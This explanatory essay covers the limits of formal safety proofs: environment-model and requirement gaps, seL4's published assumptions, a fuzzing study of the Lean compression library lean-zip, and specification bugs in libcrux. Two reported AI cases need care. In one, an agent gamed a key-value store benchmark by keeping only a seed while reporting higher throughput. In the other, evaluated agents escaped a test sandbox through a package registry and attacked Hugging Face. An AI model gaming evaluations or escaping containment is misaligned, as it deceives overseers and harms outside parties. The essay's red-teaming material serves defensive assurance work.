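# Testing the assumptions behind formal safety proofs: why proved systems fail and how red-teaming finds the gaps

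## What a safety proof establishes and what it assumes

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program or machine behaves as a written description requires. A safety proof establishes that a system never does some stated bad thing, such as leaking a key or letting two trains onto one stretch of track. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a separate program, called a proof checker, checks every step. Such proofs now exist for working software. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives seL4, an operating-system kernel, as one example.

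Systems with valid safety proofs have still failed. This can happen because a proof establishes safety only under certain assumptions, which may not hold for the real system.

### An if-then statement

Three things go into a safety theorem:

- P, the system itself, usually a program.
- R, the specification: the precise statement of what the system must or must never do.
- M, the environment model: the part of the proof that describes everything around the system, including inputs, hardware, other software and people. Where there is an adversary, M contains an attacker model, which fixes what that adversary can see, send and change.

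The theorem is then that P satisfies R in every run that M allows. The system therefore meets its specification if the environment model holds. The theorem is still true when the model doesn't hold, but then we can't conclude anything from it about the actual system.

*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) explains that most proved properties have the form "assuming Y is true, X is also true". For example, binary search, which finds an entry in a list by repeated halving, assumes that the list is sorted. If it isn't, the search may miss an entry that is there. Other assumptions are so ordinary that people forget they made them: the machine has enough memory, nothing else changes the program's variables while it runs, the compiler works, and an outside supplier keeps the format of its responses. Any of these can stop being true long after the proof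 is finished.

### How a finite proof covers endless runs

A small device that guards a secret behind a four-digit PIN might have a specification that allows at most three wrong guesses in a row, after which the device must lock permanently. People may use it for years and enter right and wrong guesses in any order. Nobody can test every possible history, so a proof has to cover them all in some other way.

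The usual way is an invariant, a property of the system's state that holds at every moment. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, give the three conditions that an invariant must meet:

1. It holds in every initial state.
2. No step of the system destroys it.
3. It excludes the bad state.

Each condition concerns a single state or a single step, so a prover can establish it from the code without following any run. Together, the conditions imply by induction on the number of steps that every run is safe.

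Let c be the counter in the device's memory and let w be the actual number of wrong guesses since the last correct one. The specification is about w, but the device can only read c. The environment model has three kinds of step. While c is below 3, a correct guess sets both numbers to 0 and a wrong guess adds 1 to both. Once c equals 3, the device refuses every guess and neither number changes. The bad state is w = 4.

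The proof uses the invariant that w equals c and c is at most 3. The condition "w is at most 3" is too weak on its own because it allows a state with w = 3 and c = 0. One more wrong guess from there leads to w = 4, so the second condition fails. With the stronger invariant, both numbers start at 0, and a correct guess keeps them equal. A wrong guess can only happen while c is below 3, so afterwards they are still equal and at most 3. A refusal changes nothing. This proves that w can never reach 4 in a run of any length. A thief who picks up a fresh device with a randomly chosen PIN has three chances in 10,000, or 0.03%.

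### The same device with the power cut

Now suppose that the counter sits in memory that is erased when the power fails. Cutting the power sets c to 0 but leaves w unchanged, since the wrong guesses have still happened. After three wrong guesses and a power cut, the device is in the state w = 3, c = 0, the same state that broke the weaker invariant. The thief can then make three more guesses, cut the power again, and repeat. At three guesses per session, he can try all 10,000 PINs in 3,334 sessions, which raises his chance of getting in from 0.03% to 100%. If the PIN is random, he should expect to need about half that many sessions.

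The proof is still valid, and a second proof checker would also accept it. But it covers only the three kinds of step in the model, which don't include a power cut.

Dominic Chell of the security firm MDSec describes a real counterpart to this attack in *Apple iOS Hardware Assisted Screenlock Bruteforce* (2015). The firm paid about £200 for an "IP Box", a device used in the phone-repair trade, and tried it on an iPhone 5s running iOS 8.1. The box enters PINs over USB. It also connects directly to the phone's power source and cuts the power after each wrong PIN, before the phone has written the failed attempt to its flash memory. The attack worked even when the phone was set to erase its data after ten failures. Each attempt took about 40 seconds, so trying all 10,000 PINs would take about 111 hours. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 8.1.1* lists a flaw that let someone holding the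 phone exceed the limit on failed passcodes. Chell thought this might be the same flaw but had not confirmed it.

He was testing a product feature, not a theorem, but the same step was missing. The security blog Insinuator noted at the time that attackers had already used this kind of trick on smart cards, where the usual fix is to count the attempt before checking the PIN. A smart-card engineer could probably have identified the gap in the device's environment model immediately.

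### Three gaps, of which a proof closes one

Krentsel and colleagues provide terms for describing failures like this. In their account, people and AI agents build software by revising P until an evaluator, such as a test suite, a reviewer or a formal proof, accepts it. The evaluator judges P against R under M, but R only approximates what people want, and M only approximates the world in which the system will run. This leaves room for three different gaps.

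- The requirement gap is the difference between the specification and what people wanted.
- The model gap is the difference between the environment model and the real conditions of deployment.
- The evaluation gap is the case where a check passes a system that breaks its own specification inside the model.

One of their examples has both a requirement gap and a model gap. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent reported about six times the throughput, and its version passed every correctness test, but the program no longer stored the values. Because the benchmark's values were predictable, it kept only a seed and regenerated them on demand. The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its clients supply. The model gap was that the benchmark used predictable values,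 which real clients do not supply. Fixing either gap would not have fixed the other. An evaluation gap is more ordinary, such as a timing bug that breaks the specification in a rare case the tests never reach.

A sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every run the model allows, not just the runs somebody tried. It does not close the model gap or the requirement gap. In principle, someone could have proved the seed-keeping program correct against that specification and that benchmark. The PIN device has a model gap because its model leaves out power cuts. It also has a requirement gap, since a device that refused every guess, even the correct PIN, would satisfy its specification.

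Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, more work generally cannot close these two gaps permanently. A claim that M leaves out nothing important is a claim about what lies outside M, so no reasoning within M can establish it. Adding power cuts to the model produces a larger model, which may also leave out something important. Nor can everything be tried on the real system, because many of the conditions that matter are too numerous, expensive or dangerous to stage, and some do not exist yet. The requirement gap persists because people can often recognise that a behaviour is wrong when they see it, well before they could have stated the rule it breaks.

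Both gaps can close completely for an adder of 8-bit numbers if the only requirement is the correct sum modulo 256 for each of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. They reopen if the adder's timing or its behavior when hot also matters. For most systems the realistic aim is to narrow the gaps, and a proof over a wrong R or a wrong M is dangerous because it "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively".

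The two gaps sometimes overlap. Computer Things gives the example of published correctness arguments for binary search that treated integers as unbounded. In many programming languages, a large enough sum overflows, so the program fails on large lists. This error can be described as either a wrong property or a false assumption.

### An older argument, and a reply to it

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made this section's central point in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The paper opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were reflecting off the risen moon. The officials who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev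 was in New York that day.

Nobody had proved the Thule system correct, and Smith saw no reason to think a proof would have helped. A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, but people write both in terms of the same model of the world. If that model leaves out the moon, the program can meet its specification perfectly and still raise a false alarm. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

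He also gives an example of a requirement gap. A programmer who wants to factor numbers specifies that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then tries 14, hoping for 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. If the programmer forbids the answer 1, the next version may return −1 and −14.

The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson later took the same position. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she argues that formal verification shows only that two formal models are consistent with each other, and she attributes almost all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

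Peter Ladkin disputed part of this in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He accepts that a proof does not in general guarantee what its users intended, and says almost everyone in the field agrees. But he rejects the conclusion that verification can never show that a system does what people want. Where the requirement is itself mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, there is no troublesome model between the program and its subject. This seems right, and the 8-bit adder example supports the same point. However, it applies to few of the systems that people worry about, and Ladkin himself treats the missile-warning system and the hospital drug dispenser as uncertain cases.

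His more useful idea here is to write the assumption into the claim. If a system has property P only while its hardware works, he would prove "either the hardware is failed or P" instead. If P then fails, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. For the PIN device, the claim would be that either somebody has cut the power or there have been at most three wrong guesses in a row. That claim is true even though any thief can open the device. Stating an assumption helps when its truth depends on chance or wear, because somebody can then estimate how often it will fail. But when an adversary can make the assumption false at will, stating it mostly shows the adversary where to start. The method is also limited to assumptions that somebody has thought of.

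### Why one attack outweighs any number of passed tests

Attackers and defenders need very different kinds of evidence, and Kang and Kim explain the difference in terms of logic. Write Viol(P, x, s) for "program P, run on input x for s steps, has violated the specification". Anyone can settle a single case of this by running the program for s steps and looking. Safety is the claim about all cases together:

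Safe(P): for every input x and every number of steps s, Viol(P, x, s) is false.

Logicians call this a Π1 statement, which means it consists of "for all" followed by a condition a machine can check. Its negation, that Viol(P, x, s) is true for some x and s, is a Σ1 statement. A true Σ1 statement has a finite witness, which here is an exploit. An attacker needs only one exploit, while a defender who has run a million tests has settled only a million of the cases the claim covers. Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970, as Kang and Kim cite, that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

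Kang and Kim prove that failing to find a violation cannot guarantee that a program is safe, even if the search is clever or run by an AI system. Any computable method for choosing inputs, combined with any computable rule for when to give up, will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, provided that a violation can still occur after some harmless computation has run first. A better method finds more of the exploits within a given budget, but an unsuccessful search looks the same whether no exploit exists or the search has not reached it yet. The result follows from Turing's theorem that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

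The theorem is about procedures that must work for all programs, so it does not prevent anyone from proving one particular program safe. "Infinitely many" also doesn't indicate how often a serious search goes wrong on the programs people build. Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, whereas most engineers would say that a long, competent attack that fails provides some assurance. A real computer also has finite memory, so in principle somebody could check every state it can reach. With n bits there are up to 2ⁿ states, which makes this infeasible for anything with billions of bits but feasible for the PIN device, whose counter has four values. But the check would take its states and steps from the same model as the proof, so it would also miss the power cut.

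### Where risk remains after a proof

Within the model, a correct proof gives the defender the advantage, because no counterexample exists for an attacker to find. Kang and Kim identify four places where the risk has moved.

A safety proof first assumes that the program that checks it is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. People have found checkers that were unsound. Soundness is itself a "for all" claim, with the same difficulties as any other safety claim.

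The checker relies on a theory, the system of axioms and rules in which the proof is written. A safety statement proved in the theory is true as long as the theory is consistent. If the theory proved Safe(P) and Safe(P) were false, some particular x and s would give a violation. The theory could prove that violation too, since it can reproduce any finite computation, so it would have proved both a statement and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this assumption always remains. But every proof in the theory shares it, and logicians have studied it for a century, so few testers would start by questioning it.

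Third, a safety proof assumes that its definitions are right. Somebody had to decide what counts as a violation, and the formal definition of "no escape" may not match what anyone means by escape. This mismatch is the same problem as the requirement gap.

The last is the fit between the model and the deployed system, which Kang and Kim call the schema. It fixes which real channels count as inputs and which real events count as violations. Their example is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested that environment using a model in which the package registry was a channel for fetching software packages. The agents found that they could also make the real registry send requests of its own. No formal proof was involved, but Kang and Kim point out that a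 proof about that model would have been valid and the escape would still have happened.

If the checker or the theory is faulty, the evaluation gap was never closed. A poor fit is mostly the model gap, and it is the one of the four that comes up again with every new deployment. An adversary can also test the fit on the live system.

### Looking for the run that the model left out

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or AI systems acting as adversaries, to make a safety claim fail. Once the claim has been proved for the model M, a red team would waste its time by keeping to M's rules, unless it had reason to suspect the checker. It looks instead for a run that the deployed system can perform but M does not contain, and in which the claimed property fails.

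A run that M does not contain breaks an assumption of the proof, but the system may still be safe. Computer Things notes that provers sometimes add an assumption only because it makes the proof easier, and the code may behave well without it. For example, a PIN device that writes each attempt to permanent memory before checking it would keep its count through a power cut, even if its proof assumed a steady power supply. The team has a counterexample only once someone has managed to enter a fourth wrong PIN.

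A red team also has to test the real system. Smith observed that a simulation tests a program against the model but never tests the model against the world, because the simulation is built from the model. A red team using a simulator of the PIN device with three kinds of step and no power switch could search for years without finding an attack that cuts the power. The IP Box worked because it was wired to a real phone's power source.

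If the team finds nothing on the real device, it, like any other tester, still hasn't shown that the environment model includes everything that matters. That is a claim about all cases, and each failed attack settles only one. Kang and Kim describe a better situation, in which a sandbox has few enough ways out to list. Someone can then check every one, and the remaining question is whether the list matches the system as deployed. In July 2026, a list with the entry "registry: fetches packages" would have included the relevant way out but described it incorrectly.

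## Listing the assumptions behind a proof

A tester who wants to attack a proved system first needs a list of what the proof depends on. A proof tool can produce part of this list automatically. The rest has to come from someone who reads the code and finds out how people will use it. There are six steps:

1. Read the theorem as stated, including its preconditions.
2. List the axioms it uses and any proofs that somebody skipped.
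3. Draw the verification boundary, the line between code that has machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them.
4. List the trusted base: everything the proof relies on without proving it, such as the proof checker, compiler, runtime and hardware.
5. Write down what the environment model permits and forbids.
6. Compare the proved version and configuration with the one in use.

For each assumption, the tester then records the evidence for it, what fails if it is false, and what a test would cost.

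### seL4's published list

The developers of the seL4 kernel publish a list of this kind, and it is a good model for others. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs cover the kernel's C code and, on some processors, the compiled binary too. They rest on these assumptions about the rest of the system:

- About 340 lines of ARM assembly, which mostly handle entry to and exit from the kernel, are correct.
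- The hardware follows its specification, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation buffer correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a consistent starting state.
- The proof includes every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs.
- Only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. Some devices can also write to memory by themselves, which engineers call direct memory access (DMA), and such a device could overwrite the kernel.
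- The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this.

The details make the list useful to a tester. The line counts show how much code a reviewer would have to read. The entry on DMA shows that anyone who adds a driver for such a device must verify it or lose the guarantee. On the condition about memory, the developers concede that the proof checker can't tell whether they missed something: "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". They also write that they know the assumption about leaks is false, because the model leaves out timing. An attacker could therefore learn a secret by measuring how long the kernel takes without contradicting the proof.

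The developers list two further assumptions separately: that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker handled this proof correctly. They advise anyone worried about the proof to start with the main list, because its assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble.

The list has also changed. Klein and his co-authors (2009) assumed in the original proof that the compiler was correct. An automatic tool now verifies the output of the compiler and linker on supported processors, if the kernel is built with the right settings. With the wrong settings, the compiler must still be assumed correct.

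This makes the sixth step important even for seL4. The seL4 project warns that some properties hold only on some platforms and configurations. According to a caveats file that came with an older version of seL4, only one combination of processor and board had the full set of correctness proofs. Knowing that a system uses seL4 is therefore not enough to tell which theorems apply.

The developers call their list of assumptions exhaustive, a claim that is more convincing for the code than for the devices and hardware around it. *Which code is verified?*, a thread on the project's forum, explains that all the kernel's C code ends up in one file. Every function in that file has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or is never called by the kernel. If anything is missing, the proof fails. No tool can make the same check for devices and hardware, so that part of the list includes only the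 assumptions the developers thought of.

### What the lean-zip theorem covers

lean-zip is a compression library written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a tool for writing and checking proofs. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, announced the result, as de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, had converted the widely used C library zlib to Lean with little human guidance. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. The main one, in ordinary notation, is:

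decompress(compress(d, l)) = ok d, for every level l and every byte array d smaller than 1 GiB.

Here "ok d" means that decompression succeeds and returns d. The 1 GiB limit is 1,073,741,824 bytes. De Moura calls the limit an artifact of how the AI built the proof and expects such limits to disappear as the tools improve. But it is part of the theorem, and a summary can easily omit it. De Moura's slides from March (2026, *Lean*) describe the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input," although the theorem at the time did not cover a 2 GiB file.

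By June, slides on the Lean website (2026) showed a newer theorem without the fixed limit. Instead, the caller gives the decompressor a maximum output size, and the theorem applies if the data is no larger than that. This theorem is better, but it still has a precondition, which the calling program now has to satisfy.

Even below the size limit, the theorem on its own doesn't establish that the output is smaller than the input or that any other program can read it. If compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, decompress(compress(d, l)) would be d for every d, so the pair would satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. Showing that other programs can read the output would require a proof about the file format. Senjak (2018) had earlier produced one kind of basis for such a proof by formally defining the standard for Deflate, zlib's compression format, in the proof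 assistant Coq, and had also proved a round trip. lean-zip has other theorems about its compression code, and a tester would need to read them too before deciding which of these gaps remain. Passing zlib's tests is some evidence that the formats match, though de Moura goes too far in saying that it confirms equivalent behaviour.

The round-trip theorem also covers only compressed data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. A file from the internet may not have come from any compressor. For such a file, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the decompressor will return an error, or even that it will stop.

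### From the theorem to a list

An axiom is a statement that a proof uses without proving it. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms behind a theorem and also shows whether any proofs were skipped, which Lean programmers mark with the word `sorry`. Most Lean proofs use a few standard axioms that need little attention. A proof that uses `native_decide` needs more, because this shortcut compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the answer, so the proof also relies on the compiler being correct. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Lean developers considered a change that would record this trust as an axiom. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) described the shortcut as well known to have soundness bugs. De Moura's announcement gives no axiom list for lean-zip, but anyone with the source code can produce one in minutes. A clean list is good evidence but not a guarantee, since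 Openwall (2026) published a report of a fault in Lean's proof checker that allowed a false statement to be proved without axioms.

The verification boundary takes longer to draw. One practical method is to follow outside data from where it enters the program until it reaches a function with a theorem. In lean-zip, a ZIP file first reaches `Archive.lean`, which reads sizes from the file's headers, requests memory and loads the compressed bytes before the proved decompressor receives them. Kiran Gopinathan, publishing as kirancodes, tested lean-zip in April 2026 and reported in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that this archive parser has no theorems. An attacker's file therefore reaches unproved code first. Even a tester can misplace this boundary. Earlier in the same article, Gopinathan describes the code under test, including the archive handling, as "purely the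 verified code".

The trusted base includes Lean's proof checker, the compilers that turn Lean code into a running program, the operating system, the hardware, and Lean's runtime, the C++ code that allocates memory and reads files while a Lean program runs. A fault in the proof checker could mean that the theorem is false. Several independent proof checkers now exist for Lean, which helps with this problem. They don't help with a fault in the runtime, which leaves the theorem true but means the machine no longer does what the theorem describes.

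Even two projects in the same language can have different trusted bases. SampCert, a Lean library that generates random noise to protect people's privacy in published statistics, uses its own tool to produce the deployed code. According to the slides from Lean, its users have to trust that tool instead of the Lean compiler.

The lean-zip theorem treats compression as a mathematical function, so its environment model omits the file system, other users and the possibility of running out of memory. The *lean-zip* README, by kim-em, describes two risks that result from these omissions. While lean-zip extracts an archive, another user of the same machine could replace a directory with a link to somewhere else. The functions that decompress data piece by piece also have no limit on total output, so callers who handle untrusted files have to track the total themselves.

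Finally, people who use lean-zip may not be running the proved code. A March 2026 copy of the README describes lean-zip as "Lean 4 bindings for zlib", meaning code that lets Lean programs call the C library. Its examples use `Zlib.compress`, but the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`. Gopinathan confirms that the project offered the C library as an alternative to the proved Lean code. Someone who follows the README could therefore install a "verified" library and run unverified C. They would be exposed to bugs like one that zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists as fixed in 2026, which let a function write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

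Together these steps give a list that a team could have written before running any test:

| Assumption | Evidence for it | What fails if it is false | Cost of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program calls the proved functions | Weak: the README's examples use other names | The theorem doesn't apply to the program | Minutes |
| No proof was skipped and no unusual axiom was used | None in the announcement | The theorem may be false | Minutes |
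| Other programs can read the output | zlib's tests passed | Users can't exchange files | Hours |
| The decompressor copes with files that lean-zip did not produce | zlib's tests passed | Crash or endless run | A fuzzing run |
| The archive parser copes with hostile headers | No theorems | Crash, possibly worse | The same fuzzing run |
| The runtime allocates as much memory as the program requests | Use by other Lean programs | Memory corruption | The same fuzzing run |
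| Callers limit the total output when streaming | A warning in the README | The machine runs out of memory | Hours |
| Nobody swaps a directory for a link during extraction | None: the README lists this as a known weakness | Files end up in the wrong place | Hours |
| Lean's proof checker accepts only valid proofs | Independent checkers exist | The theorem may be false | Hours to recheck one proof, weeks to audit the checker |

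### Deciding what to test first

One way to rank the list is to estimate the chance p that a test would refute an assumption, the harm h if the assumption is false, and the cost c of the test, then sort by p × h / c. When there is an adversary, p has to include failures the adversary could cause on purpose, even those that would almost never happen by accident.

For example, suppose we rate harm from 1 to 10 and measure checking time in hours. If there is a 30% chance that the program calls the wrong functions, with a harm of 5, and checking takes a quarter of an hour, the score is 0.3 × 5 / 0.25 = 6. A 50% chance that hostile headers cause trouble, with a harm of 3 and 10 hours of checking, scores 0.15. A 5% chance of trouble from the runtime, with a harm of 10 and the same 10 hours, scores 0.05. One fuzzing run tests both the headers and the runtime, so together they score (0.5 × 3 + 0.05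 × 10) / 10 = 0.2. A 1% chance of trouble from the proof checker, with a harm of 10 and 200 hours of auditing, scores 0.0005.

Somebody else would choose different numbers, but the first test would still rank above the last if the estimated chance of a wrong function call were a thousand times smaller. The formula's main weakness is that it scores assumptions separately, while an attack can depend on two of them failing together, as happened with lean-zip.

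### What the test found

Gopinathan removed the theorems, specifications and documentation from lean-zip before giving the code to a Claude agent, because an agent that knew the code had been proved might give up early. Gopinathan also removed the C version of zlib, so the results apply only to the Lean code.

The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find one that makes it misbehave. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel against six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, decompression and compression. It also used tools that detect invalid memory accesses, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed the program and one memory vulnerability.

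The memory vulnerability was in Lean's runtime. To create a byte array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes. The extra 24 hold information about the array. A 64-bit machine does this addition modulo 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then allocates about 23 bytes and has the operating system read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. The information about the array takes up 24 bytes, so all the data from the file lands beyond the space the runtime requested.

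A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this fault by listing its compressed size as 2⁶⁴ − 1. The archive parser passes that number to the runtime without comparing it with the size of the file. The attack therefore needs both the missing check in the unproved parser and the runtime's miscalculation of the allocation. If the parser had checked the number, attacks through ZIP files would not have exposed the runtime fault, but other Lean programs would still have had it. According to Gopinathan, the runtime fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending.

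The other bug is a denial of service, where an attacker stops a program from working. If the header gives a size of several exabytes, the addition doesn't wrap around, but the machine can't supply that much memory and lean-zip crashes. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the stated size with the file first and handles the same case without crashing.

The number of executions is a poor measure of how thorough the search was. The addition wraps around for only about two dozen of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of the size n. If the agent had chosen sizes uniformly at random, 105 million attempts would have had about a one-in-seven-billion chance of hitting one of them. An engineer who had written down the assumption "the runtime allocates as much memory as the program requests" could have tried the largest possible size by hand. Gopinathan gives a five-line program that does this.

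The agent found no memory fault in the proved code, but the round-trip theorem is probably only part of the reason. Lean's language rules prevent many memory errors in ordinary Lean code, even without proofs. Claude, which assessed the code without knowing about the proofs, credited the type system. The fuzzers also tested for crashes and invalid memory accesses, so the lack of either in the proved functions is weaker evidence that decompression always returns the original data. The theorem already covers that for inputs that meet its preconditions.

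### Was it fair to say that the proved program had a bug?

Readers objected that Gopinathan's title overstated the result. Lean had checked proofs about the compression functions, and no bugs were found in those functions. The title could also make people think that Lean had accepted a false proof, which would be much more serious because it would cast doubt on other theorems too. Gopinathan states in the article that both bugs were outside what the proofs cover.

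The objection is right about the theorem, since nobody found data under 1 GiB that failed the round trip. But someone who opens a ZIP file runs the parser and the runtime along with the proved functions, and a crash in any of them is equally bad for that person. The title is more reasonable as a reply to the promise, in slides, of a proof "for every possible input". By May, slides in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) used the narrower phrase "Round-trip correctness", which is much harder to misunderstand. If that phrase had come with a list of assumptions from the start, there would have been little to argue about.

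### Signs of a bad list

A list of assumptions is not much use if no test could refute them. No test could refute "the runtime works correctly when used correctly", for example, because its author can blame any failure on incorrect use. A better version is "for every n, a request for n bytes returns at least n bytes or reports an error", which a single call with n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 refutes. The seL4 developers write that their assumption about cache management is true if the functions "are used correctly", which would have the same problem on its own, but their proofs also state the conditions in formal logic, where a tester can look them up.

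A tester should also be suspicious of a list that contains only preconditions and axioms. These are the easiest assumptions to collect because a proof tool can print them. The tool doesn't report on a neighbouring file that nobody tried to prove anything about, so such a list for lean-zip would have omitted both the parser and the runtime.

A missing version number or configuration is another warning sign, since the reader can't tell whether the list describes the system they have. An assumption that depends on people who may not know about it is also a warning sign. According to lean-zip's README, callers should limit the output of streaming decompression, but the developer of a calling program may never have read it. The evidence column for this assumption should stay blank until somebody looks at that program's code.

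## Testing whether the specification says what was meant

Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no items out of order. A sound proof checker would accept a proof that this program is correct. To rule it out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. lean-zip's round-trip theorem has a similar weakness, since a pair of functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it.

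A proof can't close a requirement gap like this one, but a tester can look for places where the specification differs from what people wanted. A specification is too weak if some wrong program satisfies it, and too strong if some correct program doesn't. For example, a sorting specification is too strong if it requires every item to be greater than the one before it, because then no output is acceptable for the list 3, 3.

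### Trying programs that are wrong on purpose

The most direct test for weakness is to write wrong programs and see which of them satisfy the specification. Take a program that sorts customer records by age, with this specification for any output it returns:

1. Ages never decrease from one record to the next.
2. A record appears in the output if and only if it appears in the input.

A tester writes 20 wrong versions. Six put records in the wrong order, six lose records, three invent records and two change a customer's name. For each of these 17, the tester finds an input whose output breaks one of the clauses, so the specification rejects them. The other three satisfy both clauses:

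| Wrong program | Why it satisfies the specification | Missing clause |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one copy of a record that occurs twice | Clause 2 doesn't count copies | Each record occurs equally often in input and output |
| Reverses the order of customers of the same age | Their ages are equal, so no age decreases | Records with equal ages keep their original order |
| Runs forever on lists of more than 1,000 records | Both clauses apply only to output, and there is none | The program always finishes |

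The tester adds the missing clauses and tries all 20 programs again, along with at least one correct program to check that the new clauses aren't too strong. Before adding a clause to exclude the second survivor, someone has to decide whether the order of customers of the same age matters. If it doesn't, that program isn't wrong, and the extra clause would rule out good sorting programs.

The specification's rejection rate of 17 out of 20 means little, because the tester could raise it by writing ten more programs that lose records. The three programs it wrongly accepted are more useful, but they reveal only the kinds of mistakes the tester thought of. A program should not be counted as rejected because a proof tool failed to verify it, since the tool may have missed a valid proof. An input that makes the program produce a forbidden output does prove that the specification rejects it.

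### Known answers, preconditions and a second author

If a specification is executable, a tester can run it on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Standards bodies publish such inputs and outputs, called test vectors, for cryptographic algorithms. Developers normally use them to test the program. Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026) describes a pipeline by Tobias Philipp in which an AI agent's code must pass official vectors after it passes the prover, and reports that the proofs had missed several critical defects. Running the same vectors through the specification could reveal that the prover was checking the code against the wrong function.

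Where no official test vectors exist, recordings of the real system can replace them. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) did this for his own restaurant's payment system. His reference specifications reproduced all 101 recorded steps. He then removed a rule from each, once for cancelled payments and once for partial ones, and exactly three steps failed each time. The recordings could therefore detect those two omissions.

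A precondition needs its own test, because a theorem whose precondition no input can meet is true of every program. The tester should produce at least one input that meets it, preferably an ordinary one from the deployed system. A theorem can also cover real inputs but too few ways of using the program. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a library that reads data from a buffer. A prover showed that opening the buffer, reading up to 64 bytes and closing it never crashes, for any input up to 64 MB. That theorem covers only one read, so it misses a bug that appears on the second. The library limits each read to the buffer's total size instead of the amount left. With a 100-byte buffer, a second 64-byte read would copy bytes 65 to 128, and the last 28 lie outside the buffer.

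Another test is to have a second person write the specification from the original requirements without seeing the first version. The tester then searches for inputs on which the two versions disagree. This works only if the two writers don't make the same mistake. bshastry's blog reports that a comparison of five implementations of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that is designed to resist quantum computers, made about 181 million calls without finding a disagreement. But it warns that libraries that all misread the same clause of the standard would also agree.

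Dubray's code and the emulator he tested it against were based on the same misreading of the payment company's response format, so no test with the emulator could reveal the error. He found it through a single experiment with the company's own test service.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in verified libraries

In 2026, a dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux showed how specification errors can survive in a professional project. Cryspen, a Paris company that specialises in verified cryptography, develops libcrux. *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* (Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada, 2024) announced that Cryspen had written ML-KEM in the programming language Rust and formally verified its correctness. The proofs are in F*, a language for writing both programs and proofs.

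*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells security audits and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Nine of the thirteen were in code without proofs. One of them, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, hpke-rs counted messages with a 32-bit number that returned to zero after 2³² (about 4.3 billion) operations, and the library then reused values that must never repeat. RustSec (2026), the security advisory database for Rust, lists this flaw with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

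A third was in libcrux's code for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. The verifier must reject a signature if any number in one part of it is too large. *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports that, for the smallest version of ML-DSA, libcrux set the limit at 262,066 instead of 130,994. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything.

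The remaining four were in specifications or proofs, and the wrong decompression constant in ML-KEM is the easiest to follow. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, it compresses some of them to d bits, and the receiver later expands each compressed value y to approximately the original number. The standard defines this as 3329 × y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division by N to the nearest whole number by adding N/2 first and then discarding the remainder. Here N is 2ᵈ, so it should add 2ᵈ⁻¹:

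Standard: ⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Specification in libcrux: ⌊(3329y + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

The brackets mean that the remainder is discarded. The constant 1664 is right for compression, which divides by 3329, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* concludes that the author used it for both functions. The results differ as follows:

| d | y | Specification in libcrux | Standard |
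|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2496 | 1665 |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
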